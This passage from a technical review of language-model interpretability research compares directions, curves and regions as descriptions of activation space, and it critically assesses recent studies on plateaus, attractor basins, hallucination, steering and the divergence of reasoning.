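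Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For example, at "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this. Removing a wrong guess also differs from removing interference, since a wrong guess can be a clear feature.

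These corrections aren't necessary for plateaus. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, which has some of the clearest plateaus. Cancelling a fixed share of every change would also weaken the response without flattening it, so it can't by itself explain why the output suddenly jumps. The corrections do weaken when the earlier layer's contribution is more than doubled, which could help cause a jump in models that have them.

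### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true together. Training might favour wide margins, and the network might achieve them by removing interference and stretching the space between categories. How much of the effect depends on superposition is an open question.

To find out, one could train small networks on the same task with and without superposition, for example by giving one of them enough dimensions to store every feature separately. If both developed equally strong plateaus, interference would not be the main cause. If p rose as the features became more crowded, as it did in the artificial network, that would support error correction.

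The location of the boundaries would also help distinguish the two explanations. If plateaus come from margins between possible next words, the output should jump mainly where the most likely word changes. If the network rounds individual features, later activations should also jump where a feature switches on but the most likely word stays the same. Janiak and colleagues mostly compared prompts with different predictions, so their sharp boundaries fit either explanation.

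Researchers could test the surface explanation by combining known features in ways that never occur in the training data. A network that corrects each feature separately should still have a plateau around such a combination, whereas one that returns states to the surface of natural activations should move the state towards a more familiar combination. It would be best to try this in small networks, because in a language model a missing plateau could mean that the researchers had chosen the wrong features.

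## Is activation space better described by regions, directions or curved surfaces?

The error-correction account of plateaus assumes that networks store concepts as directions. Other researchers describe some concepts as curves or surfaces in the state space, or divide the whole space into regions. These descriptions make different predictions about the space between two states, such as the activations for "Monday" and "Tuesday". If each day has its own direction, a state halfway between them contains half of each. If the days lie on a curve, the point halfway between them along the curve should mean something in between, such as late on Monday night. If each day has its own region, small steps away from "Monday" should change almost nothing until the state crosses a boundary and the model treats it as "Tuesday".

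### Directions

The linear representation hypothesis combines two claims, as Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) explain in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. One is that every feature has a single direction. The other is that a state is a sum of a few features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ,

where each v is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of a feature, which is zero for most features at any moment. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates this from linear accessibility, the claim that a weighted sum of the state's numbers can recover each strength. It proves that even if both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a shortage of dimensions is not a good objection to the hypothesis.

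*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* uses a causal definition, on which a yes-or-no concept has a direction if adding that direction to the state makes the concept more probable. A direction can fail this definition even if a probe can read the concept from it, because adding the direction may have no effect. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

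Much of the evidence for directions comes from probes. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes linear representations of places and dates, and a "truth direction" that separates true from false statements on many topics. The contrastive directions are better evidence because they break plateaus more easily than mixtures do, which shows that the network responds to the direction itself. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) adds a theoretical reason to expect directions, proving that they arise from next-word prediction in a simplified model where hidden variables generate the text. All this makes it likely that many concepts have directions, but not that all do.

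Recent work on neurons somewhat strengthens the case for directions. Each neuron in a feedforward block adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so the network's weights supply a set of directions. Researchers had mostly given up on these because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both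 cases.

This doesn't rule out curves, because several neurons, each with one clear function, could cover successive stretches of a curve. The sum may also have many terms. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

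### Curves for days and character counts

Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude are two features if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. A circle can't be split this way, because a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two possibilities.

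"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also tested models on 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" On a circle of seven days, adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the questions correctly and Llama 3 8B 29.

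To test whether these models use the circle, they replaced the state's position on it with the position for another day and set the rest of the state to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire state with one from a question about the other day. Two dimensions therefore carry nearly all the information the model needs about the starting day.

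The test doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating the circle. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only eight questions correctly, and guessing would get about seven. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

The clearest example of a curve comes from a task with many more values: predicting when a line will end in text with a fixed line width. After 42 characters of a 50-character line, there is room for "tin" but not for "aluminum". Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

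A successful linear probe doesn't show that a representation is a straight line. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. These findings are compatible because a curve can advance steadily in one direction while bending in others. For example, the points (cos t, sin t, t) form a spiral, and the third coordinate gives t exactly.

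Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. First, a curve that bends through extra dimensions can separate neighbouring counts while keeping all the vectors about the same length. On a straight line, 150 counts must either stretch over a very large range or lie too close together to tell apart. Second, a network can rotate a curve. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width, and the head's response peaks shortly before the line of text is full. Multiplying two plain numbers would give a result that grows with the count instead of peaking there.

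Two interventions support this account. Removing the curve's main dimensions from an early layer had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for one count with that for another changed whether the model broke the line, even when the replacement was limited to the six dimensions.

A neater curve doesn't necessarily make a model better at the task, though. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on this problem. Training directly on line breaks gave an error of 4.6 characters, while training the model to arrange its counts along an idealised spiral gave an error of 7.3. The more accurate model fitted the spiral less well over counts from 20 to 300.

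### A ring or seven separate days?

A smooth curve through the seven days doesn't show that the space between them represents anything. Engels and colleagues saw mostly gaps between the days, but found that "very early on Monday" moved the state slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that idea, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved the state around it in equal steps. When they did this at layer 2, the activations at layer 28 changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The areas of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier researchers had seen a smooth response, but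 they had moved the state at layer 28, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also got a smoother response when they moved it there, probably because few layers remained to sharpen the response.

They then looked for concepts that might fill the gaps between days. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Sentences expressing uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. They put the state nearer the centre, on the line from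 the centre to one of the days, rather than between the two days.

This is good evidence that the ring is seven separate states. But there are exactly seven days of the week, each with its own name, so they are more likely than most concepts to be discrete. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the logits for the names of the days, the pattern weakened but didn't disappear. They leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. The character counts are closer to a continuous concept, and the evidence for seven separate days doesn't show that these 150 closely spaced values are discrete too.

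### Fitting regions to activations

Researchers can also start from regions instead of looking for them on a curve. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a statistical method called a mixture of factor analysers. It treats the activations as a collection of overlapping clouds, each described by a centre and a few directions in which it spreads. An activation x from region k has the form

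x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

μₖ is the region's centre, a point in the state space. Wₖ contains the region's own directions, and z gives the distance to move along each. The remainder ε is noise, which the method treats as independent in each dimension. Shafran and colleagues set the number of directions, called the rank, to ten. An activation of 4,096 numbers can then be described approximately by its region and ten coordinates within it.

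The method also gives the probability that an activation belongs to each region, called the region's responsibility for it:

responsibility of k = πₖ pₖ(x) / sum of πⱼ pⱼ(x) over all regions j,

where πₖ is the share of activations that come from region k, and pₖ(x) is how densely that region's cloud covers the point x.

The region with the nearest centre doesn't always have the highest responsibility for a point. Suppose two equally common regions in a plane have centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0). The first has a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the second has the reverse. The point (2.5, 0) is closer to the second centre, but the first region spreads more widely along the horizontal axis, so the formula gives the first region a responsibility of 69 per cent.

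To fit the model, Shafran and colleagues first place the centres by simple clustering, then adjust the centres, directions, shares and noise together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. They trained 12 mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations for each mixture.

Some of the resulting regions were narrow, such as one for the word "in" in various contexts. Others were broad and covered a theme such as films. Directions within narrow regions more often tracked grammar and form, while those within broad regions more often tracked meaning. In the film region, for example, directions separated genres.

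Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number increased, but Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000 regions. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in normalisation and attention between the models may contribute, but they did not test this.

### What a region label preserves

To find out whether the regions matter for behaviour, Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark that tests whether a method can locate the part of the state that carries a particular variable. The experimenter changes that part and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The four variables were the continent, language and country of a named entity, such as a city, and the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

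The table gives accuracy in per cent, with Gemma first and Llama second. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a supervised method that uses labelled examples to learn which part of the state carries the variable.

| Variable | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 / 70.6 | 85.7 / 81.6 | 84.2 / 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 / 56.8 | 64.0 / 67.3 | 69.7 / 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 / 57.6 | 60.0 / 62.8 | 67.7 / 64.1 |
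| Option position | 64.9 / 65.6 | 80.2 / 70.5 | 92.0 / 91.7 |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder in every comparison, but DAS beat the mixture in six of the eight, with a lead of more than 20 points for option position in Llama. The mixture is fitted without labels, but this test used labelled examples to choose which of its parts to change.

Shafran and colleagues repeated the test in Gemma using only the regions' centres. Accuracy for continent, language and country hardly changed, but accuracy for option position fell from 80 to 39 per cent. So a readout that gave only the region would preserve a city's continent but lose much of the information about which option the model will choose.

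They also tried steering by moving the state part of the way towards a region's centre. Another model then rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the region's theme. On Gemma, the median score was about twice that for directions from sparse autoencoders. On Llama, it was about a third higher overall, with weaker results at layer 8. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than steering with either regions or sparse autoencoder directions, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method.

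### Clusters and regions of equal behaviour

The experimenter chooses how many regions a mixture has. Shafran and colleagues used 1,000 to 32,000 in their main analysis and 25 to 250 in the benchmark above. Mixtures with more regions described activations more accurately, but the gains shrank gradually, so no particular number stood out as the true one. Adding regions didn't consistently improve steering either.

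Single concepts also spread over several regions. Emotion, for example, covered a neighbourhood with separate regions for happiness and surprise. Of the 670 regions that Shafran and colleagues examined, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent shared it with all three. The number of regions is therefore a poor estimate of the number of concepts.

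Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the regions are discrete either. Eight straight line segments can follow a circle to within 8 per cent of its radius, and 32 can follow it to within half a per cent. A mixture with many regions could therefore fit a continuous ring very well.

A cluster need not be a stable region. Shafran and colleagues fit the mixture to activations alone, so it could group states with different effects or split up states with the same effect. The option-position result is evidence of the first problem, because the centres alone should have been enough if the output were the same throughout each region.

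Blending the centres of two neighbouring regions would test whether the border between them matters. If the clusters are also stable regions, the output should jump at the border. Shafran and colleagues moved states towards centres by 15 different amounts but reported only the best text scores, so we can't tell where along the path the output changed.

The weekday study did compare clusters with sensitivity. In web text, activations for the same day were scattered almost as widely as the distance between neighbouring days, because the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven clear clusters appeared, consistent with the seven areas of low sensitivity. A method that groups whole activations could easily miss these clusters and group them by context instead.

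### Different descriptions for different parts of a state

The weekday results also show that different descriptions can fit different parts of the same activation. The day behaves like a choice among seven regions. The time of day varies along a direction almost at right angles to the ring, and moving the state in that direction changes the predicted hour but not the state's position on the ring. The context adds a separate shift.

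The best description also depends on scale. A mixture uses regions at a coarse scale and continuous variation within each region. On the character-count curve, ten features from a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. These ranges overlap, so the relative strengths of two or three neighbouring features locate a count much more precisely than knowing only which feature is strongest.

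The most suitable description can change during a single computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku first represents the character count on a curve. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular sets of dimensions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A difference of one character can then decide whether the model starts a new line. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real activations, it ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't 91 per cent of the time.

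## Do regions predict what a model will do?

A region helps to predict behaviour only if states inside it lead to similar outputs that differ from those of states outside it. Researchers have tested this for a single pass through the network by moving an activation from one region to another and checking the next word. For whole texts, they have tested whether an early word or a short disturbance determines how the text will end. The evidence from single passes is better because experimenters can record and change the whole activation, whereas many studies of whole texts measure only a small summary of what the model wrote.

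### Barriers between real activations

Finlayson and colleagues, working mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, searched for regions by moving activations around circles. A straight path can make an activation very long, and the layers then add almost the same vector to it wherever it is. A circle keeps the length fixed. If x is a real activation, x̂ is its direction with length 1, and u is another direction of length 1 at right angles to it, the points on the circle are

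γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

The point on the circle at 0 degrees is x itself, and the point at 180 degrees is −x. Finlayson and colleagues ran points from around the circle through one or more layers and measured the output's speed, meaning how far it moves for each small step in angle. The layers squeeze neighbouring states together where the speed is low and pull them apart where it is high. Finlayson and colleagues call a stretch of low speed between faster stretches an attracting basin, which is a looser use of the term than Hopfield's.

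When the circle passed through two real activations, the speed was low near each and peaked in between, forming what they call a velocity barrier. For comparison, they made "Gaussian" activations, which are random but have the same average and the same correlations between coordinates as real ones, and "shuffled" activations, which take each coordinate from a different real activation. Pairs of these artificial activations generally shared a basin.

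They then tried to tell real pairs from artificial ones by barrier height alone. They scored this with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The scores were between 0.938 and 0.996 in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. This is better evidence than the earlier comparison with random numbers in GPT-2, because the artificial activations share many statistics with real ones.

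But if almost any two real activations have a barrier between them, the regions must be small or very numerous. As in the blending experiments, knowing an activation's region might then tell us little more than the current word. Finlayson and colleagues took their activations from random positions in random documents, so most pairs probably differed in the current word. They expect more complicated results for the same word in slightly different contexts, where the activations may lie on a curved surface.

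Finlayson and colleagues also found that layers generally make real activations slightly longer, while many layers make artificial (Gaussian) ones shorter. In the best layer of each model, the change in length alone separated real from artificial activations with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, although at layer 36 of Qwen 3 it was no better than guessing. As artificial activations passed through more layers, their change in length became more like that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues infer that the model moves them towards more natural states. This is plausible, but change in length is a single number, and two states can match on it while differing in almost everything else.

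### Moving an activation into another basin

To connect basins with behaviour, Finlayson and colleagues first studied refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They found a direction associated with refusing by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The model's activations lay in a basin on the compliant side of this direction when it answered "Why is the sky blue?" and in a basin on the other side when it refused to answer "How do I poison someone?"

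They then asked the model about the sky again, but moved the activation at the first position of the answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its later activations also tended to lie in the refusal basin without being moved there. Researchers usually steer a model towards refusal by pushing the activation at every position a little, but here one larger push was enough.

The later activations are weaker evidence than they seem, because once the model has written the opening of a refusal, that opening is part of its input at every later step, and the text alone could keep it refusing. The example also doesn't show that the basin matters, because an equally large push that ended outside the basin might have had the same effect.

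A larger experiment on languages addresses the second problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles fell into three basins, the largest of which was English. Finlayson and colleagues moved activations around a circle from English towards Chinese and recorded the model's top prediction at each point. The predictions were English in the English basin and Chinese in the Chinese basin. Here the region does predict the language of the next word, though this is only a coarse aspect of the word.

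If crossing into the Chinese basin causes the language to change, steering should work best when it moves the activation inside that basin. The usual method adds the same vector to every activation, so it will sometimes fall short and sometimes overshoot. Finlayson and colleagues instead chose a strength for each activation that moved it to where the speed was lowest in the neighbouring basin. They compared this method with an untuned fixed strength, a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations, and the best strength for each activation, which can be found only by trying many strengths and checking the output.

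The table gives the percentages of top predictions that were Chinese and that were clearly not Chinese. The rest, such as punctuation, were ambiguous. Each test used 10,000 tokens. The tuning used Wikipedia, so the results on other web text show how well each method works on unfamiliar material.

| Steering strength | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Wikipedia: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese |
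|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.16 | 59.23 | 18.74 | 58.61 |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.18 | 68.07 | 8.18 | 74.81 |
| Set to land in the basin | 10.55 | 69.10 | 6.61 | 77.94 |
| Best for each activation | 4.43 | 79.13 | 3.92 | 82.36 |

On other web text, aiming for the basin reduced the failure rate from 8.18 to 6.61 per cent, which closed 37 per cent of the gap between the tuned strength and the best possible choice. On Wikipedia it closed only 9 per cent. The basin's position is therefore useful for choosing a strength, but the best strength depends mostly on other factors.

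This is causal evidence that an activation's position affects the output, because changing the position changed the predictions. It is less clear whether the barrier itself matters. Any method that adapts the strength to each activation might beat a fixed strength, even one that simply moves every activation to the average Chinese position along the same direction. Comparing the original method with this simpler one would show whether using the basin helps. The evidence on real and artificial pairs, and on where each language's activations lie, is observational.

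*There are walls in language models* describes a similar effect in Gemma 3 27B. Across 64 prompts, activations formed separate clusters for different types of response, such as listing facts and telling a story. Pushing an activation across the gap between clusters changed the type of response abruptly, but some of the original content carried over, and one story had a lighthouse keeper named "Paris". In that case, the cluster predicted the type of response but not its content.

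### Is an average activation an attractor?

Some researchers use "attractor" for a much simpler object. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on prompts about four fictional worlds, including those of Harry Potter and *The Lord of the Rings*. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share few words, but their activations at layer 24 were close together. Chytas and Singh averaged the activations for each world and called the average its attractor.

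They suggest that the layers act like a contraction, a rule that brings any two points closer together each time and so leads to a single fixed point, as in the looped models that settle. To support this, they look for one rule of the form

V → MV + t

that, repeated several times, carries the prompts' starting vectors to their activations at the chosen layer. M is a matrix and t a vector, and they fit both separately for each concept.

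The weakness of this argument is that the fitting procedure requires M to be contracting. A good fit therefore shows that a contraction could have moved these prompts' activations as the model did, but it doesn't show that the model's layers pull in other nearby states. The clusters are also clearest at different layers, such as layer 19 for programming languages and layer 27 for natural languages, and activations that only pass through a region at one layer have not settled there.

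The averages are still useful. When Chytas and Singh converted the Harry Potter average directly into word scores, the top words included "Hogwarts", "wizard" and the pound sign, which did not occur in the prompts. They also used averages to detect questions about authors that a model is supposed to have forgotten. On the largest version of this test, they blocked over 90 per cent of such questions while keeping the model's general usefulness high. Subtracting an average for toxic text reduced a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7, but the results preserved less of the original wording.

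None of these applications depends on attraction. Subtracting an average moves the activation in a fixed direction, which is ordinary steering, and comparing an activation with an average is a simple way to detect a topic. English examples from two datasets with different styles formed two clusters, so an average may reflect the source of the text as well as the concept. An average should be called an attractor only if later layers move disturbed activations towards it. Until someone shows that they do, "cluster centre" is a more accurate term.

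### Does the first word commit a model to a false answer?

A hallucination, meaning a fluent but false statement, might begin with one unlucky word and persist because the model continues from it. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) tested this by randomly sampling 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and two false completions. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the correct answer, Naypyidaw, three times and with a false answer, such as "Yangon", 17 times.

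Before the first word, the model's predictions had to be identical in correct and false runs, because the same prompt went through the same arithmetic. Immediately afterwards they were usually very different, as they should be, because different words can follow "Yangon" and "Naypyidaw". Akarlar interprets this pattern as early entry into one of two basins, but the text is enough to explain both findings without any basin.

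In the more informative experiment, Akarlar exchanged activations between runs of the same prompt. At the most effective layer for each direction, putting an activation from a correct run into a false run corrected the answer in 33.3 per cent of trials, while the reverse produced a false answer in 87.5 per cent. Akarlar concludes that the false basin is easy to enter and hard to leave.

The comparison lacks an essential control. When the model tried the prompt again with no activations exchanged, only 10.4 per cent of its answers were correct, so many correct runs might have gone wrong even without a false activation. Putting an activation from one correct run into another would have shown how often this happens, but Akarlar's controls cover only attempts to correct false runs.

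The numbers are also very noisy, with 24 trials for each condition. Three of the experiments include the same condition, in which a run is corrected with a single exchange at layer 20, right after the first word. The success rates were 12.5, 20.8 and 29.2 per cent. Akarlar reports that exchanging activations at four successive steps raised the success rate from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent, and takes this as evidence that the false basin is deep. That increase is not much larger than the variation between repeats of the same condition.

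Models can also recover from a bad start. One completion counted as correct first continues the false claim that the Amazon flows through Europe and then rejects it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes interrupt themselves with phrases like "wait, that's not right" and return to the subject while an experimenter is still steering them away from it. Llama 3.3 70B did this explicitly at a rate of only 3.8 per cent, and smaller models did it less often.

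### Basins or types of prompt?

Akarlar also trained a probe on the activation at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict how often the model would hallucinate. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.776 with the actual rates, but it had probably learned to recognise the type of prompt. The prompts came in categories with characteristic wording. For example, many of those about invented people and places named a fictitious theorem or treaty and asked the model to continue. The correlation was −0.05 within that category and −0.20 among prompts with false premises.

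The same problem may affect a more ambitious theory. In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) average a model's states for nearly empty prompts such as "Hello" and define a basin as the ball of states within some distance r of this average. They prove that a state that enters the ball stays there if every later layer shrinks its distance from the average by at least a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.8, for example, the distance falls to 11 per cent of its original value after ten layers, and most of what distinguished this prompt from others is lost. The conclusion depends on this assumption, though, and layers also stretch some differences.

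Their main experiments instead measure how well the states of true and false answers separate around their averages. In three of the four smaller models, the AUROC was about 0.98 on one set of factual questions, but for summaries it was between 0.51 and 0.68 in all four. Cherukuri and Varshney explain that a factual question has one right answer while a text has many good summaries. However, the pattern changed in the two larger models. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.57 on the factual questions and 0.94 on questions about common misconceptions, which should be hard to separate according to the theory. The experiments on the larger models used far fewer examples, so they don't isolate the effect of size, but the results are evidence against a general law.

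On another set of questions, the separation was perfect in three of the models after only one to three layers. A model is unlikely to have computed which answers are true by then, so the separation more likely comes from a difference in the wording or format of the two groups.

Cherukuri and Varshney also moved the states of true answers towards the average state of false ones, and found that the probability of hallucination rose. But they report measuring this probability with a classifier they had trained to tell the two groups apart. Its score would rise as a state approached the false group even if the model still wrote the same words.

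### Conversations that end in characteristic places

Long conversations between two copies of a model often drift towards the same kind of ending. The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in 2025, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such states in debates of up to 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They used a separate program to convert each reply into an embedding, a vector of 384 numbers that is similar for similar texts.

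Conversations between copies of the same model began in a shared area and ended in different areas depending on the model. The pattern remained when Ko and Geiping dropped the roles of supporter and opponent, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. These results are reasonable evidence that models have characteristic styles in long conversations.

Their measure of separation is weaker evidence. For each model A, they take the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model B, and divide it by the spread of A's own replies, meaning their average squared distance from their centre. They treat a result above 1 as a sign of separate basins, and every model exceeds 1. But the average squared distance between two groups always equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so

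score = 1 + (spread of B + squared distance between centres) / spread of A.

This score is above 1 whenever B's replies vary at all. Two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models in the comparison scored less than that. The score alone doesn't show that the groups are separate, though groups with close centres can still be separate in 384 dimensions.

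Ko and Geiping found that when different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each had talked to itself. They also measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual ending, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.665 on average and Claude Haiku 0.266. Ko and Geiping conclude that Haiku is a strong attractor for other models.

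Chance can produce some of this movement. If a model's conversation with itself happened to end unusually far from where its partner's did, its next conversation would probably end closer to the partner's area, whoever it was talking to. Repeating each model's conversation with itself and measuring the apparent movement would give a fair baseline. The differences between models are harder to explain by chance. The style of the replies also changed. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners did this more with Haiku than with copies of themselves.

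An embedding is itself a low-dimensional readout. A cluster of embeddings shows that some texts are similar by the embedding program's standard, but the models that wrote them could have been in very different internal states. Plotting only two dimensions of the embedding loses more information. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) plots the embeddings of sentences that a model repeatedly revises, and warns that there may be further traps in the other 766 dimensions. The traps in that experiment are easy to verify without an embedding, because the model produces the identical sentence for thousands of steps.

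### Does a disturbance last?

A basin should hold a conversation in place after a small push, while a large push should move it to a new place where it stays. Kaplanski (2026) tested both predictions in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini continue its own text for 30 steps and inserted other text along the way. He then compared the ending with that of an undisturbed run by embedding the recent text from each and clustering the embeddings.

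About 40 tokens of well-chosen text were enough to make half the runs end in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners. But random sampling alone made two undisturbed runs of the same prompt end in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time. With 400 tokens, the rate was about 67 per cent, some 32 percentage points above that baseline. Researchers who report how often a disturbance changes the final cluster, without giving this baseline, could mistake sampling noise for movement between basins.

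Whether the change lasted depended mostly on what the program kept in the model's input. In one version, it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so the inserted text disappeared after 10 to 15 steps. Even with 400 inserted tokens, only about 16 per cent of runs had moved to a new cluster and were still there at the end, while 36 per cent ended anywhere outside their old cluster. When the program kept the whole history, 75 to 80 per cent of runs ended outside their old cluster after an insertion of 1,500 tokens, and about half ended in the new one.

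If the inserted text had pushed a run into a new basin, the run should have stayed there after the text was gone, but most runs did not. When the model kept the whole history, it could still read the inserted text at every step, so a lasting change doesn't show that the run had crossed into a new basin. Kaplanski's method may underestimate persistence somewhat, because the embedding covers several recent steps. Judging only the final reply raised measured persistence from 16 to 27 per cent for the largest insertion.

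The way the program updates the input can itself produce what looks like a basin change. In another version, each output replaced everything before it, and almost any inserted text changed the ending. This was nearly inevitable, because the inserted text had replaced the model's entire input. When the model saw the text for one step and the program then kept only the model's own output, the ending changed only 12 to 32 per cent of the time. Kaplanski accepts that his clusters describe text and do not prove that the model has attractors inside it.

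### Small differences that grow

Two runs can separate even without sampling noise. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights, which writes out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought). They removed sampling noise by always taking the most probable word, added a tiny random vector to the prompt's embeddings, and compared the resulting texts.

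In about 90 per cent of pairs, both runs began with the same words. The difference between their internal states stayed small and sometimes shrank, as one would expect near the middle of a stable region. Then one word differed, and the two texts quickly diverged.

Within a single pass, the disturbance grew in the early layers, levelled off, and shrank towards the end, but the layers did not erase it. In the middle layers its size was proportional to its original size, so halving the original disturbance halved the effect there. A small remaining difference has no visible effect while one word is clearly the most likely, but it can decide which word the model picks when two are almost tied.

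A disturbance is more likely to change at least one word in a longer text. If each word independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a text of 2,000 words would stay the same only about 14 per cent of the time. The complete text can therefore be unpredictable even when activation plateaus make nearly every word predictable.

Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back attention could reach. When each position could attend only to itself, the disturbance could not spread, and the texts never diverged. With windows of intermediate size, the disturbed prompt moved outside the window before it had changed a word, so the texts again stayed the same. With large windows, the texts diverged after a delay. As in Kaplanski's experiment, what the model could still read determined whether the disturbance had a lasting effect.

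Jaca and colleagues, who describe the model as chaotic, give good evidence that it is sensitive to tiny changes, but not that it is chaotic in the strict sense. Strict chaos means that small differences grow exponentially, but their measurements showed sudden jumps that an exponential curve fitted poorly. A choice between two nearly tied words is enough to cause such a jump. The experiments on complete texts also used only one small model.

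These results count against the idea that a chain of reasoning simply settles into a basin. Nearby runs moved apart instead of coming together, and a single run often stayed in one part of the state space for a while before moving abruptly to another, frequently when the text changed subject. However, the distances compare the texts and internal states along the way, not the final answers, and two chains of reasoning can use different words and steps but reach the same result.

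## What information does a projection destroy?

In experiments by Jaca and colleagues, two runs of a model produced the same words for a while although their internal states already differed. During that time, nobody who had only the words could have told the runs apart. How much this loss of information matters depends on which states occur and what someone wants to know about them.

### Changes that leave a readout the same

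The simplest projections are linear. To compute each of its k values, a linear readout multiplies the state's d numbers by fixed weights and adds the products. For example, the readout (a + b, c) reduces a state of three numbers, (a, b, c), to two. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes the state but not the readout, so (3, 1, 5), (4, 0, 5) and (2, 2, 5) all give (4, 5). The null space of a linear readout is the set of changes to the state that leave the readout the same. In this example, it is the line through (0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0).

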